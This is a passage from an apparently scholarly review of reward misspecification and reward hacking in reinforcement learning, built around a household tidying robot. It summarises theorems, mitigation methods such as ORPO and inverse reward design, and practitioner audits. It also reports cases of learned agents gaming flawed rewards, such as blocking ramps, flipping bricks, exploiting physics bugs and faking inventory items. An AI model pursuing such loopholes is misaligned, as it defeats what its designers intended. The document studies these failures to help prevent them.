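so that each extra point on either scale costs more than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a limit of this form in an example about recommending online content. The household's satisfaction is the sum of the two scores, but the robot's reward is tidiness alone.

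| Tidiness (the reward) | Comfort (omitted) | Household's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

Early in training, the household benefits because the room is untidy and the guest can lose a little comfort without much harm. An engineer who watched only this part of training would have good reason to trust the reward. Later, each gain in tidiness is smaller and takes away more of the guest's comfort, until the household is worse off than it was at the start.

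The paper's first theorem shows that if the process settles down, the omitted attribute always ends at its minimum. Suppose the robot settled while comfort was still above its minimum. It could then earn a higher reward by sacrificing a little comfort and spending the time saved on tidying, so it had not yet reached the best point. This holds however much the household values comfort, because the reward doesn't include that value.

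Whether the result is a disaster depends on two further conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is roughly true when each attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources spent on it. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under the first condition, people's satisfaction will eventually drop below any given level if the minimum for an omitted attribute is low enough.

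The second condition shows why physical limits are useful. An arm that cannot move faster than 20 centimetres per second or press with more than a few newtons of force can still annoy a guest, but it can do only limited harm. The optimiser may still reduce comfort to the lowest level those limits allow.

The model also assumes that every attribute competes with the others for resources. Comfort often does, since a robot can save time by moving fast, passing close to people and reaching across them. But comfort doesn't compete when the room is empty, and folding napkins to match doesn't make anyone less comfortable. The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly a real learning algorithm would reach the bad outcome. The meta-review from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), records a similar concern about how far the results apply to current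 real-world settings.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the robot to leave unchanged every attribute that the reward omits. Any gain in a suitably chosen reward is then a gain in the true objective. But to keep comfort constant, the robot would have to detect changes in comfort, and the engineer could not provide a way to measure them.

The other remedy is for people to revise the reward as the robot works. This alone is not guaranteed to help, because a badly behaved robot could do great damage for a tiny gain before anyone reacted, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Revision is guaranteed to help if the robot never wastes resources, changes the world slowly enough, and has a reward that always includes the attributes people currently care about most. In the table above, the household would let the robot pursue tidiness until the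 two scores were about equal, and then change the reward or stop the robot.

### Proxies that hold until a robot optimises them

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that if nearly every proxy counts as hackable under a definition, that definition cannot separate reasonable proxies from bad ones. They start from how engineers choose proxies, which is to imagine ordinary behaviour and pick a measure that correlates with good results there. Laidlaw and colleagues represent ordinary behaviour by a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

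In one of their simulations, a few automated cars were trained to improve the flow of traffic on a highway. The true reward was minus the total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which raised the average speed by letting highway traffic move faster, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. People rarely park on a ramp, so the correlation's failure in that situation could not be seen in ordinary driving.

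Distance from a guest could fail as a measure of comfort in the same way. When a considerate person tidies a room, the guest is probably more comfortable the further away that person keeps. But a robot trained to maximise its distance might stay in the corner directly behind the guest's chair, which a considerate person would not do.

This definition suggests penalising the robot for ending up in situations that are rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the difference between the new policy and the base policy with the chi-squared divergence, χ². For each state and action, they divide how often the new policy visits it by how often the base policy does. They then average these ratios over the new policy's visits and subtract 1. Suppose the new policy spends a tenth of its time leaning over the guest and spreads the rest in the same proportions as the base policy. χ² is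 about 0.8 if the base policy spends a hundredth of its time leaning over the guest, and about 9.8 if it spends only a thousandth.

They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy score must rise by more than 0.54 standard deviations in the first case, and 1.88 in the second, before the formula guarantees any true improvement. If the base policy never visits a situation, the formula offers no guarantee for policies that do.

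Their training method, ORPO, therefore maximises the proxy return minus a multiple of √χ². The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The glucose task is to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and its proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. In the tomato task, a robot waters plants on a small grid, and the proxy adds a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered to the robot.

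| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every case, optimising the proxy alone produced a policy worse than the base policy, while adding the penalty produced one better than the base policy. In traffic, the penalised policy achieved most of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, but in pandemic control it achieved only about a ninth. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of decisions, and a policy cannot learn about a cost missing from its reward by staying close to ordinary behaviour.

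Laidlaw and colleagues also tried the more common penalty on changes in actions, which worked less well in all four simulations. Small changes in action can add up. In the glucose task, giving slightly less insulin each time left patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a robot that passes one centimetre closer to a guest on each trip will end up at the guest's elbow, although no single movement looks unusual.

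These results may not carry over to a home. In each simulation the true reward was a formula, and the table reports the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A household has no such formula for tuning the penalty. The definition also sets a low bar if the base policy is poor. Under it, a robot that unsettles guests slightly less than a clumsy predecessor is not hacking its reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy and proves that the corrected reward is not hackable in this sense. This guarantees a policy at least as good as the reference policy, but not necessarily one that people would call comfortable.

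### Planning for the worst plausible true reward

Many true rewards could have the same correlation with a given proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. For any given policy, the worst reward is the one that gives it the lowest score while still having correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy (their name for the base policy). They derive a formula for this reward, so training needs no separate search for it. The resulting objective resembles ORPO's but has a different penalty.

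The new method did much better than ORPO on the worst-case measure. In the traffic simulation, ORPO's worst-case score was about −19,600 and the new method's was about −268, both in standard deviations of reward under the reference policy. In the glucose simulation, the scores were −27.5 and −1.7. But a household has one true reward, and it is unlikely to be the worst possible one. Results on the simulations' actual true rewards were mixed. ORPO did better on traffic (−666 against −750) and tomatoes (9.10 against 8.24), while the new method did slightly better on glucose and also did better on pandemic control. ORPO's pandemic score in this replication was −12.84, below the reference policy's −12.01, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

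The engineer also has to choose r without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues choose the value with the best worst-case score, which was 0.3 for traffic. The traffic policy beat the reference policy's true score of −1,004 with r at 0.3 or 0.4, but scored below it at each of the other six values they report between 0.1 and 0.8.

One version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. This rules out implausible adversarial rewards and shows the engineer which features make the policy most vulnerable. The method's advantage shrank when the true reward included a feature missing from training. Liu and colleagues list choosing meaningful features as an unsolved problem, and it is a large part of the difficulty of specifying rewards for comfort and naturalness.

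### Treating the written reward as evidence

The approaches described so far take the proxy as given and limit how hard the robot pursues it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wanted, taking into account the situations the engineer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass, and it behaves well. Later the robot comes across lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that optimizes the reward as written drives into it.

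A robot using inverse reward design asks which true rewards would explain Alice's choice. It assumes that she was likely to write a given proxy to the extent that the proxy produces good behaviour on her test maps:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return on the test maps)

The number β measures how good the robot assumes Alice is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true reward, given the proxy she wrote. Her proxy provides no evidence about lava, because her test maps contained none and a reward with a huge lava penalty would have led to the same behaviour there as one without. The robot draws a sample of plausible true rewards, plans for the worst of them, and goes around the lava.

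Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on simulated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the harder tests, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square's appearance. It still entered lava less often than a robot that followed the reward literally. Both did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and targets. The literal robot struggled because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. The robot using inverse reward design had more trouble working out which true rewards were plausible because it planned on terrain that the classifier had already labelled.

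The method would help a household robot most in situations the engineer never considered. If nobody tested the robot around toddlers, the reward is no evidence of how to behave near them, so caution makes sense. But the robot would be just as cautious about harmless novelties. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava, and a tidying robot might refuse to go near a guest's unfamiliar suitcase. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, requires the robot to solve many planning problems, and uses a simple model of human error. The researchers did not test it with real designers.

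Inverse reward design helps less when the engineer has misjudged an ordinary situation. For example, the comfort penalty in the table-setting reward makes it optimal for the robot to hurry past a seated guest. If the engineer had designed that reward for evenings with guests, the robot would infer that the engineer probably wanted it to hurry past them. The method relies most on the engineer's reward in the situations the engineer had in mind, and a formula for comfort can be wrong there too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to use its uncertainty to ask the designer further questions.

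## Recorded cases and controlled tests of reward hacking

The theory shows only what training on a flawed reward can do, but some ordinary training runs do end that way. In a few cases, the researchers described the reward in enough detail to trace the fault to a missing term, a measurement that didn't capture what they intended, a badly chosen weight, or the simulator.

### Missing terms

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, which earned reward on the part of each lap that approached the goal, about half the distance.

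Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to added rewards that are not derived from a potential function. The reward for the robot that could earn endless points by carrying a fork back and forth had the same fault.

Sometimes a reward function omits a harm that its designers did not expect. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 surprising results from machine learning, including one from a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Researchers trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils, and it kept the plasma stable, which the physicists had thought impossible. But it used coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. An engineer would have known not to use them that way, but the reward had no term for strain. The physicists asked the researchers not to repeat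 the strategy because they feared it would eventually break the machine.

The team retrained the network without control of those coils, and the new controller kept the plasma stable without the strain. They didn't need a formula for strain because they could remove the controller's means of causing it. A household could similarly keep its robot out of rooms with guests, but then the robot couldn't tidy around them.

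### Measurements that miss their target

Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm learned nothing from a sparse reward for the finished stack, so they added smaller rewards for intermediate stages. The arm received 0.125 per step for having its fingers around the first brick, 0.25 for having that brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for a finished stack. They reasoned that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it.

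An early version of this reward measured the brick's height from the wrong point, which was on the underside, according to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). The arm learned to flip the brick over, which raised the underside and earned the grasping reward without a grasp.

According to Krakovna and colleagues, a fuller reward would require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. An engineer could easily forget one of these conditions, but a stack of two bricks needs only a few. A tidy table has no such short geometric description, so an engineer who has ruled out one bad arrangement may still have to think of many others.

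A similar assumption failed in a study of simulated walking that Dharna and colleagues describe. The researchers classified gaits by the share of time each foot spent on the ground, and assumed that a humanoid could not move along with both shares near zero. Walking simulations normally restart when the torso drops too low. When the researchers removed that rule, the humanoid fell over at once and pushed itself forward on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. This was not strictly reward hacking, because their algorithm searched for varied gaits rather than simply maximising a walking reward, but it shows that a measurement can depend on an assumption that holds only for the movements its designers pictured.

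### A reward for holding on

The Lego arm also failed because of the relative size and timing of its rewards. In some training runs, it picked up the brick but never stacked it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

Over a whole episode, stacking may still have earned more reward than holding the brick. In the final version of the reward, an arm that held the brick in the best position for all 150 steps would have earned at most 0.5 per step, or 75 in total, while arms that stacked reliably earned more than 100. But an arm that is still learning will drop the brick in the wrong place many times, and it loses the grasping reward each time.

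Of the four rewards the researchers compared, only the most detailed one, which also rewarded moving the brick towards its destination, taught the arm the whole task from the ordinary starting position. They then removed the need for intermediate rewards by starting training episodes at points along the path of an arm that could already do the task, so that success was sometimes only a few steps away. With a reward only for the finished stack, the arm learned the task within a million steps in every run. Rewarding only the finished stack removes any incentive to flip the brick or hold on to it, but it requires a program that can recognise a finished stack, which is much easier to write than one that recognises a tidy room.

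### Simulator flaws

The collection by Dharna and colleagues also includes a hide-and-seek experiment from 2020, in which two teams of simulated players moved boxes, ramps and walls around a playground. The hiders earned reward for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them. The first playground had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards with it forever. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it.

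The players then found errors in the simulated physics. A player could push itself along even when its feet were off the ground, so seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelters. Hiders discovered that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The reward was not the problem, since the players did hide from and find each other.

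Some cases are hard to classify by type of fault. Dharna and colleagues note that they could also have classed the hiders' endless retreat as a case of faulty rewards, because the researchers fixed it with both a wall and a penalty.

Physical robots have no simulator bugs to exploit, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that such bugs stem from false assumptions about the world, which designers of real systems also make. For example, a designer might simulate a guest who never flinches. A robot trained with that guest could swing its arm past the guest's face thousands of times without losing any reward.

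### What case reports can establish

These cases show that reward functions fail in practice and, when the formula is known, how they fail. The repairs give some evidence about the cause. For example, the strain stopped once the tokamak team removed the extra coils.

Case reports cannot show how often reward functions fail, because people write up striking failures. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by 2020, but nobody had counted the training runs that went as planned. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 cases for being surprising, and 16 of them are new first-hand accounts from the scientists involved. They also write that most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions, which is an informed opinion that a collection of surprising cases cannot confirm.

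The same selection may hide the failures that matter most for comfort and naturalness. A circling bicycle is obvious from a few seconds of video, but a robot's designers may never notice that it passes a guest slightly too close or moves a little stiffly. These mild failures also make poor anecdotes, so published collections probably contain too few of them and too many spectacular ones.

Retelling can also blur the details. Krakovna and colleagues write that the Lego arm earned its reward for the height of the brick's underside, which sounds as though more height meant more reward. Popov and colleagues list a fixed reward of 0.25 for any height above 3 centimetres. If extra height had earned more reward, the arm could have done better by putting the brick upside down on top of the other one.

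Krakovna and colleagues also predicted that, given a slightly wrong reward, a very good learning algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a weaker algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designer wanted. Testing this requires training weaker and stronger learners on the same flawed reward.

### Nine flawed rewards and stronger learners

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early controlled test of reward hacking. They used four simulations: self-driving cars among human drivers, a government responding to COVID, an insulin pump for a patient with diabetes, and a plane flying over a river in the Atari game *Riverraid*. For each, they wrote a true reward and at least one flawed proxy, then trained policies on the proxies and scored those policies on the true reward.

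Their nine proxies had three kinds of flaw. A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with an ontological flaw uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. A tidying robot would have a scope problem if its camera covered only the table, because it could clear the table by moving everything to the floor.

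| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of flaw | Did the true reward fall? | Was there an abrupt shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
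| COVID | Too little weight on health | Weight | No | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weight | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Added penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues varied the learner's ability mainly by changing the size of its neural networks. The largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. In the typical failure, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

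The researchers checked the pattern in three other ways, each in one simulation. In *Riverraid*, the true reward was for surviving while moving smoothly, and the proxy put too little weight on smoothness. Longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Increasing network size had caused no such drop with a misweighted *Riverraid* proxy, so testing a reward in only one of these ways can miss a problem. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID simulation, more testing for infection gave the policy better information but left the proxy reward about the same and slightly lowered the true reward.

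In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the networks passed a certain size, because the policy had switched to a different strategy. When the proxy was average speed on a road with a merging lane, small networks steered their cars into the traffic and slowed the other drivers a little. Larger networks blocked the ramp, as the cars in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation did. In the COVID simulation, larger networks tightened restrictions before many infections were visible. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but the proxy left out the political downside.

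These shifts are a problem for an engineer who tests a reward on a small network and then trains a larger one, because results from the small networks gave little warning of them. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would not have helped much either. Pan and colleagues measured it over 30 runs of each policy, once very early in training and once when the proxy reward was at its highest. It was usually positive both times, though lower after training. Of the cases they checked, only the average-speed proxy on the merging road had a negative correlation.

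They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing a new policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had judged acceptable. One detector scored 88% on the COVID policies but only 57% on one set of traffic policies, where random guessing would score 50%. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one problem. Laidlaw and colleagues later found that a penalty based on the situations a policy gets into worked better than one based on its actions.

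### How far the controlled results reach

The true reward fell as networks grew in five of the nine cases, but this can't be used to estimate how often rewards fail in practice, because Pan and colleagues built the flaws in on purpose. None of their simulations involved a robot arm or a walking robot. The true reward fell in three of the four cases with ontological errors and one of the four with weighting errors. This is consistent with the view that choosing what to measure is harder than choosing the weights, but four cases of each are too few to settle it.

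The true rewards were also formulas that the researchers had chosen. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was a medical measure of risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin, and the researchers counted this as a failure because they had taken the viewpoint of a patient short of money. A wealthier patient might have preferred this result. Laidlaw and colleagues did nearly the opposite in their own insulin simulation, where the proxy put cost first.

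Stronger learners do not always do worse on a flawed reward. In *Riverraid*, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. However, some policies found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

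Later experiments with video games, which Dharna and colleagues describe, also gave mixed results. In *NetHack*, a dungeon game, a language model's judgements of progress helped a program explore more effectively than earlier programs. But when the task was to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon, the program learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations and wait until another monster took on the Oracle's appearance, which the reward program counted as success. Earlier programs tested on the task had not found this trick. In *Minecraft*, a program trained on a wide range of human play learned to make a crafting table appear in its inventory without building one. The fake table earned an immediate reward but couldn't be used to make tools, which would have earned more later. A version trained only on the first few minutes of human games did not learn the trick, perhaps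 because it was already better at building a real table.

Greater ability helps a learner find loopholes, but it can also make the intended behaviour more rewarding than the loophole. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the intended behaviour earns more reward in the long run. If a robot's reward leaves out a guest's comfort, the intended behaviour often will not earn more.

### A collision penalty that was too large

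The weighting errors that Pan and colleagues tested mostly did little harm, but a wrong weight can also stop a robot from learning its task at all. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, trained a simulated robot arm to press a button set in a box. Their reward at each step was

r = 0.001 × touch + 2.5 × press − 0.2 × collision

The touch term rises from 0 towards 1 as any part of the arm nears the button, and the press term is how far down the button has moved. The collision term rises from 0 towards 1 with the force of the arm's hardest contact with the rest of the box. If the simulator works in metres and newtons, holding the button down by one centimetre adds 0.025 to the reward per step, while hitting the box with 20 newtons of force subtracts about 0.15.

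With these weights, a standard method for training several different policies at once produced policies that pressed the button. When Braun and colleagues sharply raised the collision penalty, the same method produced policies that avoided both the button and the box, and their returns were close to zero.

The task was still possible under the larger penalty. Braun and colleagues had a second method, which first searched for complete arm movements that worked and then trained policies starting from those. All of its policies pressed the button and earned much higher returns than the ones that stayed away. Pressing the button was therefore still better than doing nothing, but the larger penalty punished early, clumsy attempts so heavily that a robot learning by trial and error stopped trying before it succeeded, much as the Lego arm held on to its brick.

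This differs from reward hacking because the idle arm also scored badly on the reward it was trained on. An engineer could see from the arm's score that something was wrong, but couldn't see that from the circling bicycle's score.

The right penalty weight also depended on the learning method. Another method explored by adding random noise to the policy's network. This caused so many collisions that, even with the original penalty, its policies tended to avoid the button.

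It is sensible to penalise collisions and force against a person's skin. The care robot that pressed painfully hard on a patient's arm still scored well, so its reward evidently put too little weight on force. Raising that weight is the obvious fix, but if it is too high, the robot may learn never to touch the patient and so fail to scratch the itch.

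## How practitioners write rewards: surveys, user studies and audits

Most engineers set the weights in their reward functions by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward function in the previous year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had refined their latest reward function by trial and error, and half had most recently worked on a robotics task.

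Fifteen respondents had started with a reward that someone else had written, and only ten with a performance objective for the task (they could give several answers). Eighteen judged a reward by watching the trained behaviour, while two used the reward to score example behaviours. Seven had changed a reward to close a loophole, and 13 had changed one because learning had stalled. The reward therefore had to both describe the goal and help the learner, so a change made to speed up training could alter the goal unnoticed. The respondents were volunteers from two companies and two universities, so these figures are only a rough guide to wider practice.

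### Thirty practitioners and a simple task

Booth and colleagues then watched people write rewards. Their task was a version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid, in which the learner scores a point for each step without hunger but cannot eat while thirsty. The task lasts 200 steps, and after drinking, the learner has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 when the learner is not hungry and 0 when it is would match the task's scoring exactly.

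Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They earned $40, and $10 more if their learner was among the ten best. A notebook showed them a plot of each attempt's true score during training.

The researchers then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether an agent following it would eat as often as possible. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners, which means the other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward for the wrong task.

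One of them gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. Although each number looks reasonable, the best policy is to drink forever and never eat if the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the two grids in the study. A successful trip earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way to the food and about 10 for ten steps of eating before thirst returns, then loses 9 on the walk back, when the learner is both hungry and thirsty. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps. A learner that stays at the water for those 28 steps earns 8.4 if it is never thirsty, and still earns 4.8 if it is thirsty on one step in ten.

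Most participants missed such faults because they judged each situation separately. Twenty-five of the 30 ranked the four states by how good each was to be in, and only about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. The comfort term in the table-setting reward has the same kind of mistake, because a penalty on speed looks right at any single step and goes wrong only when the penalties are added up.

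The notebook also made the fault easy to miss. It repositioned the food and water for each new training run, and participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards, so many of them probably saw only a few of the 12 possible layouts. Participants who saw a reward work when the food was close could not tell from that run that it would fail when the food was far away.

All but one of the participants shaped their rewards, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain score.

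This check would not be possible for a real household task, because nobody can calculate the best policy for a living room. The 53% is not an error rate for professional robotics, where engineers have weeks instead of an hour. But the participants had only four numbers to choose and could see the true score on the screen, while an engineer working on comfort has many more choices to make and no such score.

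### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

Booth and colleagues also asked whether a reward that works well with one algorithm works well with another. They trained learners on 5,196 rewards for the same task and ranked the rewards by the true score earned during training. Then they changed one setting, ranked the rewards again and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

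| What changed | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Learning algorithm (six pairs) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

One reward gave 0.1 when the learner was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. The learner was fed for about 94,000 of the 400,000 training steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 with a discount factor of 0.99.

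Some of this is expected. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one, so the learner has little reason to walk to distant food. The researchers had also removed only the most obviously wrong rewards, and the ranking of bad rewards may be largely luck.

A few good rewards did carry over. The one that ranked first with a discount factor of 0.99 was the true score, rescaled and shifted. It gave 0.5 when the learner was not hungry and −0.05 when it was, whether or not it was thirsty. In 1,000 new runs at each of the other two discount factors, it did at least as well as the reward that had ranked first there. The original true score also ranked first with two of the four algorithms. The rescaled version did less well at the higher learning rate, so even a correct description of the task does not suit every learner. Still, the results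 suggest that staying close to the true objective helps a reward carry over.

The participants' rewards showed the same dependence on the algorithm. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was right at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better under at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a generous definition of overfitting, since one algorithm is enough. When the researchers averaged over all three algorithms, the figure was 11 of 24 (46%). This was not necessarily a mistake, because the participants' job was to do well with the algorithm they had chosen. Overfitting becomes a problem when someone else reuses the reward, as 15 of the 24 survey respondents had done.

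### An audit of driving rewards

Researchers can examine published rewards without rerunning the training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They reconstructed the reward in detail for ten of these, usually by writing to the authors. They also devised eight sanity checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, and failing any of the last four is a warning sign.

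| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they leave the goal alone | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 examined in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Order of preference | The reward ranks two drives the opposite way from nearly everyone | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Tolerance of risk | The reward favours driving at an accident rate people would reject | 9 of 9 |
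| Learnable loopholes | Trained cars misbehave in a way that earns reward | No drastic cases; one car kept to the centre of a race track when a better line existed |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out something people care about | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers tuned the reward by watching the learner | 8 of the 8 whose authors described their process |
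| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 |

The second check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. CARLA, a driving simulator, came with a reward that gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each kilometre per hour of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points when the car moves entirely into the wrong lane, and only 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes in the wrong lane at 60 kilometres per hour after 500 metres earns

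500 + 3 − 2 = 501

A parked car earns 0 points. The crash itself subtracts about 2 points, which two more metres of driving would offset. This reward therefore scores driving above parking even if every trip ends in a crash.

Two of the nine rewards did rank a crash below parking, and for these Knox and colleagues could calculate the accident rate at which driving and parking are equally good. One was a reward for crossing an intersection. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of a fifth of a second. If a crossing takes 4 seconds and the time limit is 20 seconds, the totals are

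crossing safely: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
crashing halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
staying put: −100 × 0.01 = −1

If the car crosses safely with probability p, driving and staying put are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving even if nearly one attempt in six ends in a crash. Since the crossing is about 20 metres long, that is roughly one crash for every 110 metres driven. The stricter of the two rewards allows about one crash per kilometre. By the researchers' estimate, this is 2,000 times the rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

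The designers surely did not want such accident rates. They probably chose a penalty that let the car learn, without working out the accident rate it implied. The collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 to bring the acceptable risk down to one crash in 100,000 crossings. A penalty that large could teach an unskilled learner never to move, as the raised collision penalty did with Braun and colleagues' robot arm. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value.

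A reward can fail these checks and still produce a car that doesn't crash. Under the CARLA reward, completing the trip earns 1,003 points, twice as much as crashing halfway, so a car that can finish safely scores higher by doing so. The fault matters when the car can't finish safely. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car that is stuck behind an obstacle and loses points for every moment it waits. If the wait is long enough, the car loses fewer points by hitting the obstacle than by staying put.

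The same check works on the table-setting reward. Suppose a guest's arm is in the way while the items are still a total of four metres from their places. Each step of waiting reduces the reward by 0.01 × 4 + 0.01 = 0.05. Hitting the arm with a force of 100 newtons for one step reduces it by 0.002 × 95 = 0.19. If the arm will be in the way for four steps or more, the robot earns more reward by hitting it. An engineer could find this fault by hand calculation before training the robot.

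The audit covers only research papers, and companies that put self-driving cars on the road may use quite different rewards, or none. The ten rewards examined most closely date from 2017 to 2020, and one was for a racing game, where crashes matter less. The returns also depend on assumptions about route length and speed, though Knox and colleagues expect that other reasonable choices would not change the overall findings.

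Abouelazm and colleagues found similar habits in their later review. Most of the rewards added their terms together, many left out comfort, and none adapted to the driving context. The only way they found to validate a reward was the set of eight checks, which they considered impractical to apply by hand to a task as complex as driving.

### Scoring a reward against a person's judgement

The parked-car check uses one pair of behaviours. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend the idea to many pairs with a score they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of behaviours, and the reward ranks the same pairs by their returns. The coefficient is Kendall's correlation between the two:

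σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

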